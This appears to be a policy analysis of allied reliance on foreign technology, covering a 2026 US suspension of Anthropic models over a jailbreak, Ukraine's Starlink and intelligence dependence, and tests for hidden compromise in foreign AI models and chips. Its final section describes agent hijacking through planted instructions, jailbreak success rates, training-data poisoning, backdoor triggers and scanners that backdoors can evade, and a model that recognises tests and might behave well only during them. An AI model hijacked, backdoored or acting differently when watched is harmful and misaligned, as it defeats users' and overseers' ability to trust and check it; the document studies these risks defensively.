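David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's account the next day. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once the company had fixed the problem, the technology site Tom's Hardware reports. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China,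 Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Semafor reports that officials also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern. According to the company, Fable 5 had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed, and other public models could find them too. A person close to the company told Reuters, in the story that Dawn carried, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

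Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep these abilities from China. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported. Officials could reasonably have feared that the same technique would draw out more dangerous abilities.

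Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave a more independent view after examining the jailbreak. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that she found the jailbreak easy to use but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

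Some observers suspected that the government wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other companies. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to about twenty partners at the government's request. According to informationmatters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, that restriction lasted twelve days. It fits general caution about powerful models better than a feud with one firm.

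The motive for the June order affects what an ally should do. If the order was part of a feud, a foreign ministry could protect itself by buying from another American company. If it came from caution, the ministry should expect delays whenever any American company makes a large advance in cyber capability. The GPT-5.6 restriction suggests that caution was at least part of the motive.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

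### What users and allies lost

Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so hardly anyone can have come to rely on it. The technology site TNW reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled without warning, but it cited no source, and a hospital would struggle to test and adopt a new model in three days. Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept running throughout, so most users could go back to what they had been using the week before.

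The loss of Mythos 5 was potentially more serious. Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Organisations with access could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers reached them. Axios reported that the withdrawal had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies. This is believable but hard to measure, because finding a weakness two weeks late may have done no harm or may have given an intruder two more weeks inside the network.

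Britain asked Washington for an exemption from the ban. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that the president was expected to refuse, and TNW later reported that Washington had refused. Britain had a better claim than most countries because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the ban had direct implications for defence.

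Allied leaders could also raise the matter in person at the G7 summit in Evian, France, during the first week of the shutdown. Lutnick appeared there on 17 June, and Amodei was expected to attend. The first exemptions came nine days later and went to American institutions. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

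### Denial without a demand

The episode shows that the US government can deny its allies the best American models and is willing to do so, at least briefly. But it is a poor example of coercing allies, because the United States asked their governments for nothing in return for access. The US government was pressing Anthropic, and it won commitments from the company. The motive Gowa gives for withholding goods does not fit either, since the United States gains nothing from weaker cyber defences in Britain.

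The dispute was about a company's safeguards and about China and Russia, but it also affected allies. Staying on good terms with a supplier can help a government avoid coercion, but it did not protect Britain from a rule written for all foreigners. Britain would have needed an exemption agreed in advance or a second model from outside the United States.

One case can't show how often such cut-offs will happen, but it gives some sense of scale. If an ally lost the best American models for 18 days every year, at random times, they would be unavailable about 5% of the time. That is far below the 64% at which a weaker home-built model became the better choice in the earlier example. The June order also removed only the newest models and left a good fallback, which strengthens the case for buying abroad.

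The government acted because it feared what a new model could do in a cyberattack. This suggests that such restrictions are most likely just after a jump in capability, when defenders have the most to gain from finding their weaknesses before attackers do.

The quick reversal supports the argument that mutual dependence restrains a supplier, although that dependence did not prevent the cut-off. Rozenshtein wrote during the shutdown that the government had its own reason to settle, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The shutdown also locked out American customers. Both pressures would be weaker if the government cut off a single foreign country in a quarrel with its leaders, so the June episode is a poor guide to how long such a cut-off would last.

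### British policy after June

The withdrawal gave British supporters of sovereign AI a new argument. In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited it when warning that Britain could not rely on allies to guarantee its access to technology. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the committee also criticised the government's preferred approach of becoming strong enough in parts of the AI supply chain to have leverage over other countries.

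Narayan defended that approach in a Commons hearing. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he argued that Britain was better placed to build leverage than to produce everything itself, and that a country compromises its security if it gives up the best available defence systems. The security argument is a sensible reply to calls for self-sufficiency. The leverage argument is harder to defend after June, when British expertise in testing did not win an exemption.

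Britain soon had another setback when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations received it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that no major model had bypassed the institute before. The White House had ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials. It reversed the order in October after Narayan lobbied against it, according to press reports summarised in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

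Unlike the June denial, this one concerned tests before release rather than ordinary use. It shows that the June order was not a single mistake that American officials then resolved to avoid. Lobbying also deserves more credit for this result than it did in the summer. Britain regained its access within weeks, but it had to ask for something it had previously received routinely.

British officials talked much more about sovereignty after June, but the clearest plans did not involve buying less from America. In October the government intended to use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks. Britain has no frontier model of its own, so this would presumably make it rely more on foreign ones.

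Practice changed more in Washington. The government now gets earlier access to Anthropic's most important models, and OpenAI accepted a government-approved list of first users for GPT-5.6, though it objected to making such lists permanent. British organisations received GPT-5.6 on the same day as the general public, twelve days after the approved partners, although nobody had reported a dangerous flaw. If such reviews become normal, allies will face many short delays, even if the United States never again withdraws a model already on sale.

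### The Pentagon and its domestic supplier

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account.

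On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes Hegseth's vow that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

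Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

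On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

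In this case the Pentagon ended the relationship, because Anthropic would not sell on the Pentagon's terms. A domestic supplier therefore protects armed forces from foreign governments but not from disagreements about how they may use its product. The Pentagon had far more power over Anthropic than any ministry abroad could have. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the dispute as an example of Washington using economic coercion at home to regain control of frontier AI. Anthropic has not given way, although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

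The Pentagon's experience is also better evidence than the June shutdown of how long it takes to replace a model that an organisation depends on. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. On 11 September officials expected to have the last classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon chose the timing itself and had other leading American companies to turn to, yet it needed almost seven months. A ministry that lost its supplier overnight would have to work without the model during such a transition, unless it already had a second one running on the same systems.

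## Ukraine's wartime reliance on foreign technology

Unlike the Pentagon, Ukraine has faced supply restrictions during a war. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it has relied on American satellite links and intelligence, foreign data centres, and drones with many Chinese parts. Access to all of these except the data centres has been restricted at some point.

Most of this technology is not AI, but Ukraine's military AI needs it. Ukraine's own battlefield-mapping system, Delta, combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops. Alex Karp, who runs the American software company Palantir, said in 2023 that its products were responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Karp has a commercial interest in this claim, and outsiders cannot check it. Some attack drones also carry a small processor that steers them over the last stretch when jamming cuts the pilot's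 link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her estimate is based on wartime use rather than controlled trials, but even half that gain would be large.

### What Ukraine could not have built in time

A week before the invasion, the Ukrainian parliament changed a law that had kept government data out of the public cloud. Amazon then brought in suitcase-sized storage devices, and during 2022 it moved more than 10 million gigabytes of data out of the country for ministries, universities and Ukraine's largest bank. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data centre and that hackers had tried to wipe servers elsewhere. The copies abroad survived, beyond the reach of missiles and power cuts, though nobody knows how much data Ukraine would have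 lost without them. No cloud company is publicly known to have threatened to withdraw this service.

On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. Four days later, Ukraine received its first terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine's allies have since paid for tens of thousands of terminals, according to *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* (Axe, 2026), and the network now has more than 10,000 satellites.

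Chinese parts let Ukraine build drones in large numbers. RUSI puts Ukrainian output at 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and over 2.2 million in 2024. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, credits drones with more than 90% of Russian losses. He has an interest in a high figure, though few people doubt that drones now cause most of the deaths.

### The intelligence pause of March 2025

In early March 2025 the United States froze military aid to Ukraine and then stopped sharing intelligence, to push Ukraine into quick negotiations with Russia. The intelligence pause lasted six to eight days, ending on 11 March. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates its start to 3 March, while the Kyiv Independent's *US intelligence sharing pause affects Russian aerial strikes warnings, NYT reports* dates it to 5 March.

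The pause in American intelligence sharing affected Ukraine sooner than the loss of new American weapons. AP's *Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia without US intelligence* reported that experts thought Ukraine could manage without new weapons for at least a few months, but losing the intelligence immediately made it harder to track Russian troops and ships. Ukrainian officers told the Daily Herald that they had stopped receiving coordinates for HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and for long-range drone strikes. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a service that supplies Maxar's images. The pause also affected warnings of Russian air raids.

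The effect of the pause in US intelligence and military support on the ground war is less certain. Ukraine had held part of Russia's Kursk region since August 2024 and lost much of what remained during the pause. Soldiers there called the lack of American intelligence "especially problematic", according to Meduza's *Especially problematic* (2025). But Russian and North Korean troops had already been pushing them back for months. The Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk advance* quotes an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War who thought the Russians had probably exploited the pause but that Ukraine might have lost the territory anyway.

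Unlike the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in 2026, the pause came with a demand, and it worked. Sharing resumed after Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine conceded little by agreeing, because the ceasefire also needed Russia's consent, which never came. The episode shows that a friendly supplier can coerce a country at war, but not that it could have forced Ukraine to give up something vital, such as territory.

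### Starlink from Kherson to the speed limits

SpaceX can limit Starlink by location, account and terminal speed. In September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk ordered engineers to switch off coverage in part of the Kherson region, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters (2025). Brovko, summarising the investigation for the Ukrainian news site Babel, writes that at least a hundred terminals lost service, disrupting a plan to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine still took Beryslav that November, though the shutdown may have delayed its advance and let Russian troops escape. A separate claim that Musk turned off coverage near Crimea was mistaken. His biographer withdrew it after Musk explained that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused to enable it.

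Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) recounts how Russian units fitted Starlink terminals to drones that they used to hit trucks on a main Ukrainian supply road. In early 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine by making ordinary terminals disconnect when moving fast. Ukrainian forces kept full service through special accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, but every fast Ukrainian drone that used the network now depended on that exemption.

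On the night of 14 October 2026, the exempt accounts also began to lose connection, at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h depending on the unit and the drone, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The limit soon settled at about 160 km/h and stayed there until 24 October, when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) recorded stable links above 400 km/h. Stationary terminals kept working, and the limit mainly affected strike drones, supply drones and the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026), but Ukraine has not published figures. One drone battalion told Militarnyi that the situation was difficult but under control, because it also had systems that did not need Starlink.

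It is still unclear who ordered the limit. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the White House had directed the Pentagon to restrict the service (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). The White House cited a "technical malfunction", and Trump denied making the decision. Musk first said that such limits were up to the US government, then said after service returned that SpaceX had simply enforced its own terms (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026). A buyer in this position does not know whether to negotiate with a company or a government, or whether there is a decision to negotiate over.

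Ravid (2026) reports in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* that President Volodymyr Zelensky saw the limit as retaliation for his refusal to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. But a drone specialist at a Ukrainian charity pointed out to Militarnyi that Starlink does not work over Russia, so the limit could not have stopped those attacks. If the limit was deliberate, it put pressure on Ukraine by hurting it elsewhere. There is no public sign that Ukraine gave in. In mid-November, RBC-Ukraine reported that Ukrainian attacks had disrupted nine of Russia's largest refineries. The limit ended after politicians from both American parties criticized it and a Republican senator announced an investigation. Political pressure in the United States did more to restrain the supplier than anything Ukraine could have withheld.

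Ukraine also received no advance alert of several ballistic missile attacks on Kyiv over about a week that month (Murdoch, 2026, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*). The cause is even less clear than with Starlink. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied any pause in American warnings and blamed a software problem in Ukraine's own warning system (Katola, 2026, *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*). Some Ukrainian officials also played down the failure, noting that allies had missed launches before.

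The speed limit came back around 10 November, while American negotiators were meeting Vladimir Putin. Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026) quotes Zelensky complaining that interceptors could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered drones and that some of the drones had already hit their targets. One Ukrainian official claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). SpaceX told Altman (2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*) that nothing had changed, but a Ukrainian diplomat said the company had described the problem to Ukraine as a technical issue. On 2 December the limit still applied over occupied territory and its cause was still disputed (Vivdych, 2026, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*).

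If the second limit held throughout, fast drones had full service on only about a third of the days between 14 October and 2 December. The publicly known restrictions on Ukrainian users in the first four years of the war were far milder, so an estimate of the risk of a cut-off based on those years would have been much too low.

### Chinese parts in Ukrainian drones

Until about 2024, Ukrainian makers of small attack drones bought almost all their parts from China, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Little by little away from China'*. China began restricting exports of drones and their components in 2023 and tightened the rules in 2024. Its wider mineral controls have also limited Ukraine's access to magnets for drone motors and germanium for thermal cameras. A report from the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, describes prices tripling overnight and production lines stopping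 for lack of parts that cost pennies.

But production kept growing, and RUSI cites projections of 4.5 million drones for 2025. The restrictions made drones more expensive and delayed some factories, much as the antimony ban did in the United States, but they didn't stop the industry, partly because China still sells to Ukraine. According to DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), the *Financial Times* found that Chinese suppliers serve both armies and schedule factory visits so that Russian and Ukrainian buyers never meet, but that China's policy favours Russia. China can therefore harm Ukraine without a complete embargo by making parts slower and more expensive for Ukraine to get than for Russia.

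Ukrainian companies responded by making their own frames, motors, cameras, flight controllers and radios. About 38% of the components in Ukrainian drones in 2025 were Chinese, according to The Public's *Ukraine has reached a new stage in drone production*, which cites the Snake Island Institute and an industry body. Among members of IRON, an association of Ukrainian arms makers, 95% use some Ukrainian components. That figure is a share of companies, not parts, so it would include a firm that buys only its propellers in Ukraine.

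The 38% probably understates the dependence, because Ukrainian parts can contain Chinese materials, such as the neodymium magnets in a motor or the lithium cells in a battery pack. Brovdi says that Ukrainian manufacturers have replaced imports, but RBC-Ukraine adds that Ukraine still imports batteries, carbon and some other materials, and that Chinese parts remain cheaper. If China stopped all sales, Ukraine could lose far more than 38% of its production, since a drone can't fly without a battery. Still, a country that makes its own motors can look for magnets elsewhere, which is easier than replacing every part at once.

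AI guidance shifts the dependence again, this time to the drone's processor, which no factory in Ukraine could make. A drone that can steer itself to a target no longer needs a satellite or radio link for the last part of its flight, so neither jamming nor a speed limit can stop it there.

### Looking for another satellite network

Replacing Starlink is harder than replacing drone parts. The European network OneWeb has bulkier terminals that use more power, and Ukraine would have to replace thousands of Starlink terminals because they cannot connect to it. The European Union's planned network, IRIS², is years away, and Europe has nothing like the American satellites that detect missile launches, according to The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data* (2026). Germany pays for Ukraine's Starshield contract until April 2027 but has no say over the speed limit.

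A Ukrainian company has proposed a military network of at least 100 satellites, a project that could take one to two years in good conditions. The company may need SpaceX to launch them, and without special arrangements the wait is at least 22 months (Vivdych (2026), in *At least 100 satellites, fast but maybe not as fast as Starlink*). Ukrainian officials accept that their own system will not come close to replacing Starlink. Ukraine may also have begun using an Israeli satellite service to guide attacks on refineries, though Axe's evidence for this is a social media post.

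In 2022, Ukraine had no network of its own. In the earlier comparison between buying abroad and building at home, *S* was close to zero, so even an unreliable foreign service was better than a domestic one. Starlink was a liability because others could exploit it, but Ukraine would have been less safe without it. Ukraine could have paid for a fallback sooner. A few units with other radios and more autonomous drones would not have matched Starlink, but they would have kept some interceptors flying in October.

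### How far the lessons carry

Ukraine's technology suppliers have been based in countries outside the war. Russia has jammed Starlink and hacked satellite modems, but it has not shot down American satellites or bombed data centres in the European Union, presumably because it does not want to fight NATO. In a war between the United States and China, both sides would have reason to attack satellites, cables and foreign data centres. The survival of the data Ukraine moved abroad is therefore good evidence for moving data to a country the enemy will not attack, but much weaker evidence for moving it to an ally that is also at war.

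Ukraine's experience makes reliance on Chinese parts look safer than it would be in a war against China. China has profited from selling to both sides, but if it were fighting the United States or Taiwan, it would have strong reason to stop sales altogether. Ukraine has also had almost five years to build up its own production, and allies could send supplies across its land borders. A war over Taiwan might end before a new motor factory opened, and a blockade could keep foreign parts out.

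Ukraine's experience with Starlink and American intelligence is much more relevant to countries that would depend on American help, such as Taiwan and the Baltic states, than to the United States, which has its own satellites and spies. Taiwan, whose officials worry about Musk's business interests in China, has already arranged to use the OneWeb satellite network. Treaty allies might expect better treatment than Ukraine, which the United States has not promised to defend. But the United States would also have more to lose if its allies kept fighting when it wanted peace, and it could again limit a service that they had no time to replace.

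## Tests for hidden compromise in foreign models and hardware

An altered model or chip can work normally for years until someone chooses to exploit it, so compromise is harder to notice than the satellite link failures that Ukraine's drone pilots recognized at once. A buyer can test for compromise, but tests are much better at finding faults than at proving there are none.

### What testers measure in Chinese models

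Testers can measure how capable a foreign model is, whether it refuses dangerous requests, how closely its answers follow a government's line, how secure its code is, and how easily outsiders can turn it against its user. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does much of the public testing of Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

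One of the largest gaps between DeepSeek's models and American ones was in agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as hiding malicious instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

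These weaknesses matter to a buyer, but they are not evidence of sabotage. Hartford, an open-source developer, points out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI reported no backdoors or spyware, and attributes the weak safeguards to less spending on safety training. Hartford also objects that outsiders can't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks and that CAISI left out other open models. The objection about open models is only partly right, because one of the American models CAISI tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. Hartford's suspicion of a political motive has some basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", and nine months later he signed the letter that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

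Later tests suggest that easy hijacking was a fault of particular models, not of Chinese models in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Beijing company's model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released that June. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks tailored to it, though not as long as closed American models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but went along with all ten tasks that involved developing working exploits.

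The results of such tests depend on the language of the questions. CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on politically sensitive subjects in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the bias. Results also depend on who runs the test. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) included non-public benchmarks and found it level with a model about eight months old.

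The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 measured how well it could attack other systems. Besides the simulated corporate network, the testers used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the network attack it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark.

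None of these results shows whether Kimi K3 is safe to use. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, notes that the official assessment covered the model's capabilities but not its intent. In Anzen's own tests, Kimi K3 almost always recognised that it was being tested. This makes hidden behaviour harder to detect, because a model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well only during tests.

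### Political words and insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike came closer to testing for hidden behaviour by looking for words that make a model write worse code. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. They ran every task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

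DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Each combination produced 250 programs, so 68 were vulnerable instead of about 48. A difference this large could easily occur by chance in at least one of 121 combinations. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and such differences would be unlikely to fall by chance on the subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

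CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. More plausibly, training it to follow the party line also taught it to associate these words with bad things, and this affected the code it wrote. The insecure code would harm a Tibetan power company whatever the cause, but the cause matters more to a defence ministry, because an accident of this kind is weak evidence that the developer would sabotage a foreign army.

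The researchers found the effect because they could guess which subjects to try. A saboteur would choose something that nobody would guess.

### Why a clean result proves little

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. Ordinary testing can show only that a behaviour is rare. If *n* randomly chosen prompts all get normal answers, a tester can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 3/*n* of such prompts. With 30,000 prompts, that is one in 10,000. This would be reassuring about an accidental fault, but a saboteur can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary use and send it on the day of an attack.

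A tester also cannot try every possible trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years.

A very small amount of altered training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 altered documents were enough for models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The hidden behaviour in these experiments was only to produce gibberish, so the results do not show that so few documents could plant something subtler, such as slanted intelligence analysis.

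The finding matters because developers take much of their training data from the public web, so an outsider could compromise a model, even an American or European one, without the developer's knowledge. Buying from an ally reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Searching inside the model

A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware, which runs when someone loads the file. Gutwein (2026) reports in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* that researchers found malicious files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024. Conventional security software can look for such files, but it can't find a backdoor in the model's parameters, which are large tables of numbers. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that backdoor behaviour can survive safety training.

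Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits two weaknesses of backdoors. Models tend to memorise the data that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of that data and searches them for phrases that affect the model in unusual ways. Part of a trigger is also often enough to set off a backdoor. The scanner therefore has far fewer than 10¹⁵ possibilities to search.

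According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a backdoor of this kind. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 such backdoors and finds nothing in this model, the chance falls to about 3%.

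That calculation applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test. The scanner was less reliable when the hidden behaviour was to write insecure code, which looks different every time. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 200 times as many. A saboteur could also read about the scanner and design a backdoor to evade it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that leaves little for such a scanner to find. Its trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model was related to it.

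In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from a model's parameters, without running the model, in all 14 ordinary cases. But the models were tiny by current standards, and Khilar also found ways to break the method. A buyer can instead monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites detectors that distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly without knowing the trigger, though only in models where researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

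Scanning may never be enough to rule out a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from a normally trained one, even when the tester has a complete description of both. The paper shows how to build such backdoors into some kinds of model much simpler than a language model.

### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

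China has a similar problem with American hardware. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator referred to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, but it published no technical evidence. A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and never should, because hackers could exploit them.

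Nvidia has a good reason not to build a backdoor into its chips, because it would lose customers all over the world if anyone found one. But its denial doesn't rule one out, since a company with a secret backdoor would also deny it. Inspection can't rule one out either. A chip of this generation has about 80 billion transistors, and examining it layer by layer destroys it, so a buyer can check only a few samples. The Chinese government's accusation is also weak evidence, because the government wanted companies to buy domestic chips.

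### Location checks on exported chips

The proposals in Congress were meant to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location before export. One way to do this is to time a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

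100 × *t* kilometres

from the server. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it faster than light allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence of where the chip is, unless someone has copied its key to another machine, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

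A location check reveals where a foreign buyer keeps its computing power, which is surveillance even if the aim is only to catch smugglers. The check does not by itself let anyone shut the chip down, but the buyer may be unable to verify that the mechanism does nothing else. It is especially awkward for armed forces, because a data centre cut off from outside networks for security can't respond to the server that runs the check. Exempting allied armed forces would solve this, but smugglers could then try to pose as exempt users.

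### Foreign parts in weapons

Armed forces often don't know which foreign parts they have. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that the Pentagon's main procurement database contains little information about where its contractors' suppliers make their parts. In September 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters for about a month because a supplier had discovered a Chinese alloy in a magnet, which broke American procurement rules. Hundreds of F-35s already had the same magnet. The Pentagon decided that the magnet posed no danger to the aircraft or its data and granted a waiver.

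Some foreign parts are dangerous even if nobody has sabotaged them. A 2012 US Senate report found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. In a sample of cases that investigators traced to their source, more than 70% of the parts came from China. Many were old chips that dealers had cleaned up and sold as new to make money, and worn-out chips can fail in combat.

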